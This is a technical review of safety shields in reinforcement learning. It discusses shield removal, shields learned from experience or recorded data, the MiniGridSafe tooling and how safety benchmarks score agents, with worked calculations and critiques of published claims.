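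One episode in Obstacle shows why information may not be enough to keep an agent safe. A DQN agent's belief support, the set of cells it might be in, covered several cells in two neighbouring columns. Going south was a good move from the first column but risked a trap from the second. The network valued south at 784 and west at 733, so the agent went south twice and crashed. When the belief support contained only cells in the second column, the same network valued south at −456. It had learned about the danger, but the possible gain in the first column outweighed it. A reach-avoid shield blocks such a move because it considers the worst of the possible positions rather than their average.

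Complete information made a much bigger difference. When Carr and colleagues let the agent see the full state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six grid worlds, even without a shield. So the tasks are hard because information is hidden from the agent. The belief support restores only some of that information, since it doesn't include how likely each position is.

Extra rewards for getting closer to the goal sped up early learning but could lower final performance, apparently because they encouraged unshielded agents to take risks.

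### Where agents still failed

Without a shield, the agent in Avoid learned to stay safe in its starting corner, where the robots could not reach it, instead of completing the task. It scored about −100 per episode because it lost 1 point per step, while the best policy scores 991.

In Evade, a random agent reached the door in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one, but the shield improved the trained agent only marginally. It often blocked no actions, and when it did block one, the agent usually had an equally good alternative. Many of the collisions it prevented were also so unlikely that an unshielded agent rarely collided when it took the risk.

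In Refuel, the shield could lower the return. The rover sometimes moves further than expected, and it needs some luck to reach the goal before its battery runs out. The shield makes it turn back and recharge whenever it might otherwise be stranded. When episodes lasted only 13 steps, the shielded rover ran out of time, while an unshielded one took the risk and often reached the goal. The disadvantage faded in longer episodes.

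The choice of learning algorithm mattered too. In Intercept, DQN and double DQN struggled to find the best policy even with a shield.

### From "an order of magnitude" to "can improve"

The abstract of the 2022 preprint states that shielded agents need "an order of magnitude fewer training episodes", but no table in the preprint supports this figure. The published abstract states only that a shield "can improve the convergence rate and final performance", and the results for Evade and Refuel justify this weaker claim.

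A tenfold speed-up is plausible in some of these grid worlds, but only if we count episodes rather than steps. In Obstacle, a random agent without a shield got a highly negative reward in 95% of episodes, after an average of about 12 steps, so it reached the exit in at most one episode in 20, or about once every 240 steps. With the shield, a random agent took about 47 steps to reach the exit. On these figures, the shield makes successes at least 20 times as common per episode but only about 5 times as common per step.

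A fivefold advantage is still large. Longer episodes can't fully explain it, because the step-based algorithms also did better with the shield in Intercept, where every agent trained for the same number of steps. However, the comparison leaves out the work of building a model that includes every possible transition.

### Switching the shield off

A designer might want to remove a shield because it is too cautious or to make the trained agent easier to analyze. Carr and colleagues trained REINFORCE agents with a shield and a state estimator for 1,000 episodes. They then either switched the shield off at once or applied it at each step with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. Training continued up to episode 5,000 in both cases, so the agents could still learn from their mistakes.

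The table shows the average number of violations across the six grid worlds. An agent can have at most one violation per episode.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Kept on throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The agents had not learned to be safe by episode 1,000. If all 1,867 violations came after the shield was removed, they occurred in 47% of the remaining 4,000 episodes. That is lower than the 63% for agents that never had a shield, but a safe agent would have had almost none. The mask probably kept the agents from learning, because an agent gets no feedback about actions it can never take.

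The agents had learned how to reach the goal, so their returns stayed above those of agents trained without a shield. After training, they also had about half as many violations. Early shielding therefore helped in the long run, but the agents had many accidents between losing the shield and finishing training.

Phasing out the shield worked much better. Returns matched those of agents that kept it, and violations almost disappeared. A gradual change lets the agent meet a few dangers at a time while the shield still prevents most of them. However, Carr and colleagues don't report how quickly they reduced the probability of using the shield. If it was still on most of the time until late in training, the low count of 27 violations is unsurprising. The 5 violations after training are stronger evidence if the shield was fully off by then.

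The published abstract states that agents "remain safe after initial learning in a shielded setting". That claim is too strong for either method, and clearly wrong for a sudden switch. The results seem to conflict with those from Snake, where agents trained with a shield did worse without it than agents that never had one. But the Snake researchers tested networks that had no chance to adapt to losing the shield, whereas these agents had up to 4,000 more episodes of practice.

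The returns after the shield is removed appear only as a curve averaged over all six grid worlds, with each score rescaled between 0 and 1. This scale can be misleading. In Avoid, for example, the score is (return + 1,000)/2,000, so an agent that stays in its corner and earns −100 scores 0.45. The published removal test is at least much broader than the preprint's, which covered only Obstacle.

The follow-up on larger grids adds success rates. Unshielded agents succeeded in 25% of runs during learning and 40% afterwards, while shielded agents succeeded in 90% and 95%. The follow-up also lists 3,153 and 1,023 violations for the unshielded agents, the same counts as in the earlier study, although it covers only four of the six grid worlds. The counts were therefore probably copied and don't independently confirm the earlier study.

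### Later tests of removal

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* trained simulated robots to cross an arena without hitting each other or any obstacle, while a central filter corrected their unsafe actions. It then removed the filter and tested the robots on their own, with 100 episodes for each of three training runs.

With the filter removed, robots trained with SAC all reached their goals but collided in 98.3% of episodes, because they had relied entirely on the filter for safety.

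The researchers give two reasons. The first is the action aliasing described earlier, which makes unsafe choices look good. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns only from the actions carried out, reduced collisions to 8.0% of episodes. The second is that a good filter prevents near-collisions, so the training data contain almost none and the robots don't learn how to respond to one. To fix this, the researchers generated artificial near-collisions, computed what the filter would do in each, and trained the robots to copy it. They call this distillation.

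| Training method | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| SAC with distillation | 0.0% | 95.4% | 13.0% |
| IQL with distillation | 0.0% | 93.4% | 7.0% |
| Distillation only | 0.0% | 93.2% | 2.0% |

All the robots had trained in teams of three, so the test with 16 shows how well they avoid collisions in more crowded conditions. Distillation made the biggest difference, eliminating collisions in the smaller team with every algorithm used. It has the same purpose as phasing out a shield, but the robots learn about danger from artificial examples without having to experience it. However, slightly fewer robots reached their goals with distillation. The researchers also tested the method on real quadrotors, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without contact.

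They prove that the robots' copying errors put an upper bound on the probability of a collision, but only for a simple type of motion and only if the artificial examples cover the situations the robots later encounter. The failures with 16 robots illustrate why that coverage matters.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) took another approach in *CBF-RL*. They trained a policy with a filter and added a reward term that favours actions the filter doesn't need to correct. They report that a humanoid robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. When the distillation researchers adapted this method to their own task, it worked well for a single robot, with collisions in at most 4% of episodes. With three robots and four obstacles, the same setting as in the table, collisions occurred in 44% of episodes and only 11.4% of robots reached their goals. The reward discouraged the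 robots from approaching anything, which is a problem when every route is crowded. Because a rival team adapted the method to a task it was not designed for, these results show a limit of the approach rather than a flaw in the original result.

Researchers disagree about whether removing a shield is a sensible aim. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) suggests that a shield "may be discarded" once the agent has learned an optimal policy, but recommends keeping the shield when the policy has no safety guarantee. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that a filter's guarantee covers only the corrected actions, not the policy behind it.

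*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) goes further and treats the filter as a permanent part of the robot. It calls using the same filter in training and deployment "critical", because the policy learns to work with the filter and to avoid unnecessary corrections. Oh and colleagues take the same approach. They also prove that a suitable filter does not reduce final performance, which removes one of the main reasons for taking it away. However, a designer who would accept very unlikely accidents may still want to remove a cautious shield, such as those in Refuel and Evade.

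## Shields learned from experience or from recorded data

A designer needs a safety model to compute a shield for a grid world, a water tank or Pac-Man. If no model exists, a program must learn from data what is dangerous, and the experience needed to collect that data should be counted as part of the shielded agent's training. The Pac-Man figures left out the games in which the researchers observed the ghosts, and the world-model shields for Atari could not predict violations until the agent had committed some.

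The corridor game gives an idea of the cost. A shield that knows the layout gets a random player to the exit in the first episode. Now suppose the shield starts empty and blocks a rotten tile only after the player has fallen through it. If k rotten tiles are still unblocked, the player gets through with probability (1/2)ᵏ. Otherwise the player falls and the shield adds one tile to its list. The expected number of falls before the first success is therefore

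F(k) = (1 − (1/2)ᵏ) × (1 + F(k − 1)), with F(0) = 0

For ten cells, this comes to about 8.4 falls. Even this crude shield does far better than an unshielded random player, which falls 1,023 times. But it does worse than an unshielded agent that remembers what each tile did, including the tiles that held. That agent falls only 5 times.

A list of past accidents therefore cannot replace ordinary learning. A learned shield reduces the experience an agent needs only if it generalises from one accident to others, uses knowledge that the agent lacks, or serves more than one agent.

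### Inferring a model from the agent's mistakes

In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues designed a shield that generalises. During training, their program arranges every sequence of actions and outcomes in a tree. It then merges similar branches to form a smaller automaton, and computes a pre-shield from it much as Alshiekh and colleagues did for the water tank. The program repeats this regularly as it receives new experience.

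Because the program merges cells, the shield can block an action the agent has never tried. If the program merges cells 1 and 4 of the corridor, one fall through the left tile in cell 1 is enough to block the left tile in cell 4. But if the rotten tile in cell 4 is on the right, the shield has blocked the only way forward. The program detects the contradiction and separates the two cells only after the player falls through the right tile in cell 4.

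The standard merging algorithm, RPNI, merges branches unless the data contradict the merge, so it wrongly merges many branches early in training. Waga and colleagues allow a merge only if both branches share a sequence of actions and outcomes longer than a threshold. The threshold is highest while episodes are short, so the program merges more readily as the agent survives longer. The shield also treats an action as safe until there is evidence that it is unsafe, which keeps the shield from blocking exploration.

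All the data come from the agent's own training steps, so the step counts already include the steps used to learn the shield. A designer must still define the unsafe events and reduce each observation to a few symbols. The method also assumes that nothing random happens beyond what the shield can observe.

The researchers trained 30 agents per method on seven tasks. The water tank task and the one with a car driving around a block come from Alshiekh and colleagues. In Gridworld, a robot must reach a goal without touching the walls or another robot, and in SideWalk, a robot with a camera must stay off the road. The rewards in the table are from the best controller in each training run.

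| Task | Training steps | Unsafe episodes, no shield | Unsafe episodes, shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, shield |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WaterTank | 500,000 | 1,884 | 177 | 918.89 | 921.81 |
| Gridworld | 100,000 | 6,996 | 5,623 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| CliffWalk | 200,000 | 1,493 | 478 | −69.13 | −65.93 |
| Taxi | 200,000 | 8,723 | 38 | −147.61 | −92.93 |
| SelfDrivingCar | 200,000 | 6,403 | 5,662 | 28.83 | 29.81 |
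| SideWalk | 100,000 | 374 | 273 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| CarRacing | 200,000 | 180 | 42 | 375.53 | 622.07 |

Unsafe episodes became rarer in every task, by between 12% in SelfDrivingCar and 99.6% in Taxi. An older method that learns a model without merging reduced them much less. It lowered the number in Taxi to 2,057 but made no difference in WaterTank, which suggests that generalising is useful.

The shield did not reliably speed up learning. In most tasks, it made little difference to the number of episodes or steps. The researchers published the exceptions only as curves, without exact figures. The shielded agents needed fewer episodes in WaterTank and Taxi, but more steps in Gridworld and SideWalk. (The researchers write "episodes" for the last two, but their plot shows steps.) The shielded agents also ended with lower rewards in Gridworld and SideWalk. Both reward differences are about twice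 their standard error, so they are probably real.

Waga and colleagues attribute the slowdown to longer episodes. Their plot shows that shielded agents tended to complete fewer episodes in the same number of steps, but this probably doesn't explain the slowdown. Both tasks used PPO, which learns from every step, so fewer episodes need not mean less learning. And if preventing failures slowed learning, the effect should be largest where the shield prevented the most. The shield prevented 91% of unsafe episodes in WaterTank and nearly all in Taxi, where learning did not suffer, but only 20% in Gridworld and 27% in SideWalk. This comparison is rough, since a failure may not end the episode in every task.

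Wrong merges are a more likely cause of the lower final rewards. The researchers suggest that the shield generalised too far and blocked useful actions. In SideWalk, the shield's description of a state includes only whether the robot is on the road or facing a wall, which side of the image a cone appears on, and whether the goal or a wall is in view, so many different places fit the same description.

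The extra computing time also varied widely. With the shield, training took 26 times as long in Gridworld but only 1.6 times as long in CarRacing, where the simulation itself was slow.

### Estimating the probabilities during training

Brorholt and colleagues assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Their program counts how often each action leads to each next state and turns the counts into an interval for each probability. Every 1,000 episodes, it computes a new shield from the updated intervals.

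Suppose an action sometimes makes the agent slip, and the program initially assumes that the probability of a slip lies anywhere between almost 0 and almost 1. In the default settings, this assumption has a weight of up to 10 observations. If the agent slips in 9 of its next 90 attempts, the bounds become

lower bound = (10 × 0 + 9) / (10 + 90) = 0.09

upper bound = (10 × 1 + 9) / (10 + 90) = 0.19

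With the same data, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval from 0 to 0.24. The default method therefore needs less data to give a narrow interval, but it doesn't guarantee that the true probability lies inside it.

A "robust" shield assumes the worst value in each interval, here 0.19, and an "optimistic" shield assumes the best, 0.09. If the risk limit is 0.15, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it. The default shield is robust and allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action qualifies, it allows the safest one and any whose probability of staying safe is within 0.01 of that action's.

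In the gravity task, where the rewards are near a gravity well, the agent earned less than half as much with a learned shield as with one computed from the true probabilities, though the two shields were about equally safe. After training, the agent without a shield earned 30.35, but 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe. With the shield computed from the true probabilities, it earned 19.86 and 4.5% of its episodes were unsafe. With the learned shield, it earned 8.27 and 3.9% were unsafe. These figures are averages over 100 runs.

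In most of the five environments, the learned shield also allowed about as many violations during training as the shield with the true probabilities. The agent with the learned shield usually earned less reward than the one with the true model, but it earned slightly more in the environment where an aircraft has to avoid another plane, because it took slightly more risk. The agent visits high-reward states often, so the probability intervals for those states become narrow and the states look safer than ones it has hardly explored. The shield can then keep the agent on a mediocre route even when a safer one exists.

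The researchers also mapped where agents went in antlion, a task in which an ant has to get past a predator to reach its goal. Agents with no shield, or with one based on the true probabilities, explored widely around their routes. Agents with a learned robust shield also reached the goal, but along a few narrow paths. When the learned shield used single estimates instead of intervals, the agent hardly left its starting area. The map comes from one training run, but it fits that method's low average reward.

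Brorholt and colleagues do not report that the shield sped up learning, and the reward curves show signs that it slowed learning down. Until the first update, every action looks too risky and the shield falls back on the least risky ones. In crossroads, where each episode takes 100 steps, that period lasts 100,000 steps. The first update then changes the shield so much that the agent in effect has to adapt to a new environment. In antlion, gravity and sinkholes (a task with several goals and holes), the reward dropped at this point and recovered gradually.

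More frequent updates did not solve the problem. The table shows the reward and the share of unsafe episodes after training.

| Episodes between updates | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 250 | −10.74 (9.7%) | 78.71 (5.4%) | −2.32 (0.0%) |
| 500 | −10.46 (11.0%) | 84.78 (4.1%) | 2.95 (1.9%) |
| 1,000 | 5.27 (4.5%) | 57.05 (3.6%) | 8.27 (3.9%) |
| 1,500 | 6.17 (3.7%) | 54.40 (3.6%) | 11.02 (3.5%) |
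| 2,000 | 6.06 (4.0%) | 57.93 (3.6%) | 12.92 (8.2%) |

In antlion and gravity, agents did better when the shield waited for more data, probably because an early shield is more likely to block good routes. In sinkholes, they did better when the shield waited for less data, perhaps because the goals are far apart and the outcome depends heavily on where the agent happens to explore. A user who doesn't know in advance which kind of task they have would need extra training runs to find a good setting, and those runs also use experience.

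### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from recordings and never acts during training, so sample efficiency means how few recordings it needs. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) computed the shield from the same recordings the agent learned from. The shield requires no extra data, so comparing agents with and without it at equal dataset sizes is fair in that respect.

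An existing policy, the baseline, produces the recordings, and the learning method tries to improve on it. Galesloot and colleagues tested two such methods, SPIBB and DUIPI. If an action was recorded three times or fewer in a given state (seven or fewer in one task), SPIBB keeps the baseline's probability for that action because there is too little evidence to change it. DUIPI lowers its value estimates for actions when those estimates are uncertain.

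SPIBB keeps to the baseline policy where it has little data, which is safe only if the baseline is safe. The shield therefore corrects the baseline first. It sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and divides the removed probability equally among the safe actions. If the baseline chooses each of four directions with probability 1/4 and the shield blocks one, the other three rise to 1/3. The learning method can then choose only among the actions that the shield allows.

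To judge which actions are safe, the program uses Hoeffding's inequality. If the recordings contain N attempts at an action, the margin of error around each estimated probability is

η = √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

where δ is the acceptable chance of error for one probability. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses slippery ice on a grid of 64 cells, and each of its four moves can end in up to three places, which makes up to 768 probabilities. The researchers accept a 10% chance that any of them falls outside its interval, so δ is about 0.00013. With 100 attempts, the margin is then 0.22, and getting it down to 0.05 takes about 1,930 attempts at that one action in that one cell.

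They repeated each experiment 1,000 times for every dataset size and reported both the average result and the average of the worst ten runs. With small datasets, the shielded methods did better on both measures, and the gain was generally larger for the worst runs.

Shielding had the clearest advantage in a version of Pac-Man where the player must cross a 7 by 7 maze to the opposite corner while two ghosts move at random. At every dataset size, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run. Pac-Man was also by far the largest task, with 117,649 states, so even a big dataset leaves many situations unrecorded.

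In Frozen Lake, agents with few recordings did not learn to reach the goal, with or without a shield, but the shielded agents did learn to avoid the holes that the unshielded ones fell into. In Wet Chicken, a boat gets more reward the closer it is to a waterfall and a large penalty for going over. The shielded methods kept a positive average at all dataset sizes. The fourth task consists of randomly generated MDPs with 50 states, five of them traps, where many actions carry some risk of ending in a trap. With little data, even the shielded methods averaged slightly below zero, though above the unshielded ones.

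As the datasets grew, the unshielded methods generally caught up. The shielded methods reached the same level with fewer recordings, but the researchers show the results only as curves on a logarithmic scale and do not state how many fewer.

In some tasks, more data made the shielded baseline worse, because the risk threshold stayed the same, and a threshold that suits a small dataset is too lenient for a large one. Suppose an action has a true risk of 15% and the threshold is 20%. With few recordings, the upper bound on the action's risk might be 40%, so the shield blocks it. With many recordings, the bound might fall to 18%, so the shield allows it.

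Some of the advantage probably comes from knowledge that is not in the recordings. The program receives a list of unsafe states, a list of target states and all possible transitions, whereas SPIBB estimates its model from the recorded counts alone. When data are scarce, the intervals are too wide to be informative, but the list of transitions still rules out moves that could lead straight into a hole. The shield also looks for actions that allow the agent to reach the target, so it gives some guidance on the task itself, as the reach-avoid shields of Carr and colleagues do. A comparison with an unshielded method given the same lists would have been stricter.

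### Remembering catastrophes and sharing them

In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone tested a shield much like the corridor's list of rotten tiles. Their method, ShieldPPO, stores every catastrophic state-action pair in a table and never allows it again. It requires a label that identifies the fatal action as soon as the agent takes it, which is a strong assumption because the decisive mistake may come long before the crash.

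Their test environment, LavaGrid, is a grid in which lava covers some tiles in about 6% of episodes. The agent can't see the lava and receives only a code for the current layout, so it can't generalise from one layout to another. It gets 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1,000 for stepping into lava.

Averaged over five runs, ShieldPPO quickly learned the best policy, and no other method did. Plain PPO mostly learned to stand still. One accident cancels out the rewards from a hundred successes, so an agent that repeats its accidents soon learns not to move. The table prevents repeat accidents but lets the agent keep trying. This speeds up learning, but the benefit depends on a severe penalty and on an environment designed to make generalisation impossible.

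Shperberg and colleagues then trained ten agents at once. When the agents shared one table, they reached the best policy about ten times faster than when each kept its own, because each could learn from the accidents of all ten. Together they used roughly as much experience as a single agent with its own table, so sharing saves experience for someone who needs ten trained agents but not for someone who needs one.

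An agent can also use one table of accidents for several tasks. When the goal could be in any of three corners, ShieldPPO found the best policy after 30,000 steps on average and 50,000 in the worst run, while every other method learned not to move. The lava is equally deadly whatever the goal, so the agent did not have to relearn the danger for each one.

### The price of a guarantee

A shield learned from accidents can't prevent the first accident. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by collecting data in a simulator before training starts. They sample every action in every state, calculate intervals for the probabilities of each outcome, and build a shield that keeps the total risk within a limit for any probabilities in those intervals. If the intervals contain the true values, which they do with 95%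 confidence, the agent stays within the limit during training and afterwards.

The shield gives the agent a risk budget that it can use as it likes. In the earlier four-step example, the agent may take the risky action once and must then play safe. RECREG rules this out because it divides the budget equally. The idea comes from *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025), where the shield needed the true probabilities.

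The guarantee requires a lot of data. The researchers took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each pair of state and action. Their Pac-Man model has 4,624 states even without the coins. With four moves per state, 10 samples per pair add up to about 185,000 simulated steps, and 20,000 samples per pair to about 370 million. In a version where Pac-Man sometimes slips, the smaller samples were not enough to build a shield because the intervals were too wide for any policy to meet the safety limit.

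With somewhat more data, the shield worked but was overcautious, and the agent earned less. Its rewards approached those of an agent with the true model only as the samples grew. Agents with shields built from single estimates often earned good rewards with much less data, but they frequently broke the safety limit. The safety rates were measured over 15 test episodes at a time with three seeds, so they are weak evidence for the robust shield, and the proof is stronger. In Pac-Man, where the limit is 5%, an agent that fails in 10% of its games would get through 15 games without a failure about one time in five.

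Every agent in these experiments had a shield, so the results don't measure savings over ordinary training. But they show that a good shield can require far more experience than its designer might expect.

*ProSh* (Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) does not use a separate data-collection phase. Its agent also has a risk budget, but a neural network called a critic learns from the agent's own experience to estimate the lowest future cost the agent could achieve after each action. If the agent's chosen mix of actions would exceed the budget, the shield blends in the action with the lowest estimated cost.

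A longer version, *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025), illustrates the benefit with a small example in which the expected cost may be at most 0.5. The best policy takes a risky action half the time, but an ordinary shield would always block that action.

The weakness is the critic, which knows little at first. The expected cost can exceed the budget by as much as

2Δ / (1 − γ)

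where Δ is the critic's largest error and γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 allows an excess of up to 20. In two simulated movement tasks of one million steps each, ProSh nevertheless kept costs low during training. Only one of the competing methods was about as safe, and it earned less. The researchers claim a better balance of safety and reward, not faster learning.

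### When a learned shield costs more than it saves

A shield needs stronger evidence than a learning agent does. An agent in the corridor can start relying on a tile after it has held once. Suppose a shield may allow a tile only if there is 95% confidence that it gives way at most 5% of the time. The tile must then hold 59 times in a row, because a tile that gives way 5% of the time would hold 58 times in a row with a probability of just over 5%.

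Learning the shield for ten solid tiles takes 590 steps. An unshielded agent that remembers its falls needs 37.5 steps on average to reach the exit, and a shielded one needs 10, so the shield saves each agent 27.5 steps. The total saved exceeds the 590 steps only once 22 agents have used the shield. If only steps matter, a designer training one agent on one task would do better without it.

The balance changes if no data has to be collected just for the shield, either because recordings already exist, as in the offline experiments, or because the agent collects the data while it learns, as with dynamic shielding. The remaining drawback is that a poor shield blocks useful experience, which slowed learning in Gridworld and SideWalk. Reusing what has been learned also helps, as with the Pac-Man ghost model and the shared table of accidents.

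Steps in a simulator also do less damage than real accidents. If the 590 tests are run in a simulator, the shield prevents about five falls for every real agent, including the first agent.

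## MiniGridSafe and what safety benchmarks measure

A designer does not need to write a safety model by hand or collect data for it if a program can generate the model from the game's own definition. Pranger and Könighofer made this possible for MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid games, and built TempestPy, a Python library that turns the models into shields. These tools make shields much easier to test, but they also rule out most of the mistakes that make a shield fail. Good results in these games are therefore weak evidence that shields will work when people write the models or derive them from data.

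### From a game to a shield

MiniGridSafe extends MiniGrid, a popular library of games in which an agent moves around a grid. Pranger and Könighofer added slippery tiles, which can push the agent onto a neighbouring tile, and sticky actions, which can repeat a move several times. They also added characters that work through a list of tasks, such as going to a certain tile, moving at random or following the agent.

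A program translates each game into PRISM, a language for describing systems that involve chance. The result is an MDP if the agent is alone, or a game in which any other characters do whatever is worst for the agent. TempestPy then calculates the risk of every action in every state with Tempest, a tool for computing shields that Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues presented in *TEMPEST* (2021). TempestPy runs this calculation once, before training, and stores the results, so the user can try several risk thresholds without repeating it.

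For any other game, the user still has to write the PRISM model and a function that matches each of the agent's observations to a state in the model, and either can contain errors.

### The absolute risk threshold

As in Pac-Man, the risk of an action assumes that the agent plays as safely as possible afterwards:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can achieve from s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. The shield allows the action if

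risk(s, a) ≤ δ

Here δ is an absolute threshold, like λ in Snake, and a higher value permits more actions. Jansen and colleagues used δ for the relative threshold in Pac-Man, where a higher value permits fewer.

As in Snake, if no action meets the limit, the shield allows only the safest action, or several if they tie for safest.

| Risks of the three available actions | Allowed with δ = 0.01 | Allowed with δ = 0.05 |
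|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.005 and 0.2 | 0 and 0.005 | 0 and 0.005 |
| 0.03, 0.04 and 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.03 and 0.04 |
| 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the first and last rows, the absolute rule is more sensible than the relative one. The absolute rule accepts a tiny risk even when a risk-free action is available, and it doesn't allow a very dangerous action just because the safest one is dangerous too.

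The threshold applies to each action separately, so risk can still build up over an episode, as it did in Pac-Man. Only δ = 0 prevents this, provided the agent starts in a state from which it can stay safe.

A badly chosen threshold can also make the game impossible to win. If the goal is next to lava on slippery ground, a strict shield may never let the agent approach the goal. TU Graz's *Model Checking SS25 Assignment 11* (2025) requires students to design a MiniGridSafe game with lava pools, then choose a threshold and a horizon of less than 30 steps so that the shield blocks the way to the goal. The next task is to find settings that keep the agent out of the lava.

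### The slippery cliff and the pursuit game

Pranger and Könighofer tested pre-shields in two games and averaged each result over five runs. They trained the unshielded agents with PPO and the shielded agents with a version of PPO that accepts action masks.

In the first game, the agent must cross slippery ground beside lava. On each slippery tile, it slips north or south with probability 0.1, depending on which way the tile tilts. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into the lava. One shield used δ = 0.01 and the other δ = 0.001.

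In effect, the threshold sets a minimum distance from the lava. On tiles that tilt towards the lava, an agent beside it falls in after one slip, which has probability 0.1. From the second row, falling in takes two consecutive slips, with probability 0.01, and from the third row it takes three, with probability 0.001. By this rough estimate, which ignores the chance of slipping again after a recovery, the first shield keeps the agent at least two rows from the lava and the second at least three.

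With either shield, the agent earned a high reward early in training and rarely fell. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling throughout. Pranger and Könighofer plot the learning curves but do not state how many episodes or steps the shields saved.

Under these rewards, an agent can score well and still be unsafe. An agent that falls in 10% of its episodes and reaches the goal in the rest averages 0.8 points. So does an agent that never falls but runs out of time in 20% of its episodes. Only a separate count of falls can distinguish the two. Some of the unshielded agent's falls may have come from exploration, because PPO chooses actions partly at random throughout training.

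In the second game, the agent has to reach a goal while an opponent patrols a fixed route. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal, and loses 1 point if the opponent catches it and 0.01 for every step. With a shield at δ = 0, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to evade the opponent; its reward stayed low and captures rose steadily.

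Pranger and Könighofer explain that the shield handles evasion, which leaves the agent free to learn the rest of the task. This is plausible and fits the drone delivery test, where avoiding another drone was also the difficult part. But an agent could learn a fixed patrol route, so the failure may be partly due to PPO's settings or the length of training.

In both games the shield had a perfect map and the exact probability of slipping, because the game and its safety model come from the same definition. The two differ only in how they treat the opponent. The safety model allows for the worst possible opponent, while the opponent in the game keeps to its route. This difference can make the shield too cautious but not unsafe. Neither experiment tests what happens when a designer models a game by hand and forgets a hazard or misjudges a probability.

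The method also works only for small games, because Tempest has to list every state separately. On a grid of 16 by 16 tiles, a single agent can be in 256 positions. With one opponent there are 65,536 combinations of positions, and with three opponents about 4.3 billion. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add a technique that handles many states at once, and automatic models for a robot simulator.

### How three larger benchmarks score safety

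In many other benchmarks, the agent receives a reward and a cost at each step and has to keep its average cost below a limit. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses simulated robots that incur costs when they enter hazardous areas, hit obstacles or move too fast. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) uses the engine of the video game Doom, and the agent incurs costs for things such as standing on lava or harming bystanders. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) runs robot tasks similar to those in Safety-Gymnasium on graphics processors, which makes training up to 200 times faster.

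| | MiniGridSafe | Safety-Gymnasium | HASARD | CRAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | Reward and violations during training | Reward and cost after training | Reward and cost at the end of training | Reward and cost after training, plus learning speed and excess cost during training |
| Safety limit | Risk of each action | Average cost of 25 per episode | Average cost per episode, set for each task | Average cost of 25 per episode |
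| Runs per result | 5 | Several | 5 | 10 |
| Variation | Chance events, and maps that users can change | Numbered levels, with goals that move when reached | Three levels, with a random start in each episode | Three levels |
| Safety model | Generated automatically | None | None | None |

A cost limit suits methods that learn to balance reward against safety, but it is a poor test of a shield. In CRAX, the winner of each task is the method with the highest reward among those with an average cost below 25, so an average cost of 24 counts the same as zero. A shielded robot that never touched a hazard would lose to one that often did but stayed under the limit and got slightly more reward. Neither HASARD nor CRAX tested a shield.

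Testing a method on several levels shows how much its score depends on the difficulty of the task. In Safety-Gymnasium, one method trained a simulated car to reach goals and earned a reward of 17.58 on level 1 and 3.28 on level 2, with an average cost of about 23 on both. An agent that ignored costs earned about 32 on both levels, but its cost rose from 59 to 216. Keeping the cost low therefore meant giving up much more reward on the harder level. Similarly, a shield tested on one map of a grid game might perform much better or worse on another.

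### Measuring what happens during training

A score taken at the end of training leaves out the accidents that happened along the way. This matters a great deal for shields, since their main purpose is to make training itself safe. CRAX therefore adds two measures. One is the area under the learning curve, divided by the length of training and by the best final reward of any method that takes costs into account. An agent whose reward rises steadily from zero to that best reward by halfway through training, then stays level, scores 0.75. If the same steady rise takes all of training, the agent scores 0.5. The curve is plotted against steps, so longer episodes do not inflate the result.

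The other measure is the average cost above the limit:

excess = (1 / (d × T)) × ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt

where d is the cost limit, C(t) is the agent's cost per episode after t steps, and T is the total number of steps. For example, suppose the limit is 25 and an agent has a cost of 75 for the first tenth of training and 20 afterwards. It exceeds the limit by 50 for a tenth of the time, so the result is 50 × 0.1 / 25 = 0.2. Its final score would simply show that it was safe.

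With these measures, Tomilin and colleagues found that the method with the highest average learning speed also exceeded the cost limit the most in seven of the eight tasks. In a task where a humanoid robot has to obey a speed limit, all four methods ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it earlier. For a shield that tolerates no violations, the formula would divide by zero, so a plain count of violations is better.

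CRAX also shows roughly how many runs a comparison needs. With two runs, the margin of error around an average score was about 90% of the score. It fell to 40% with three runs and 22% with five. In two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, so the result looked more certain than it did after 20 runs. The five runs in MiniGridSafe are therefore a reasonable minimum, but the single runs behind the Atari results are much too few.

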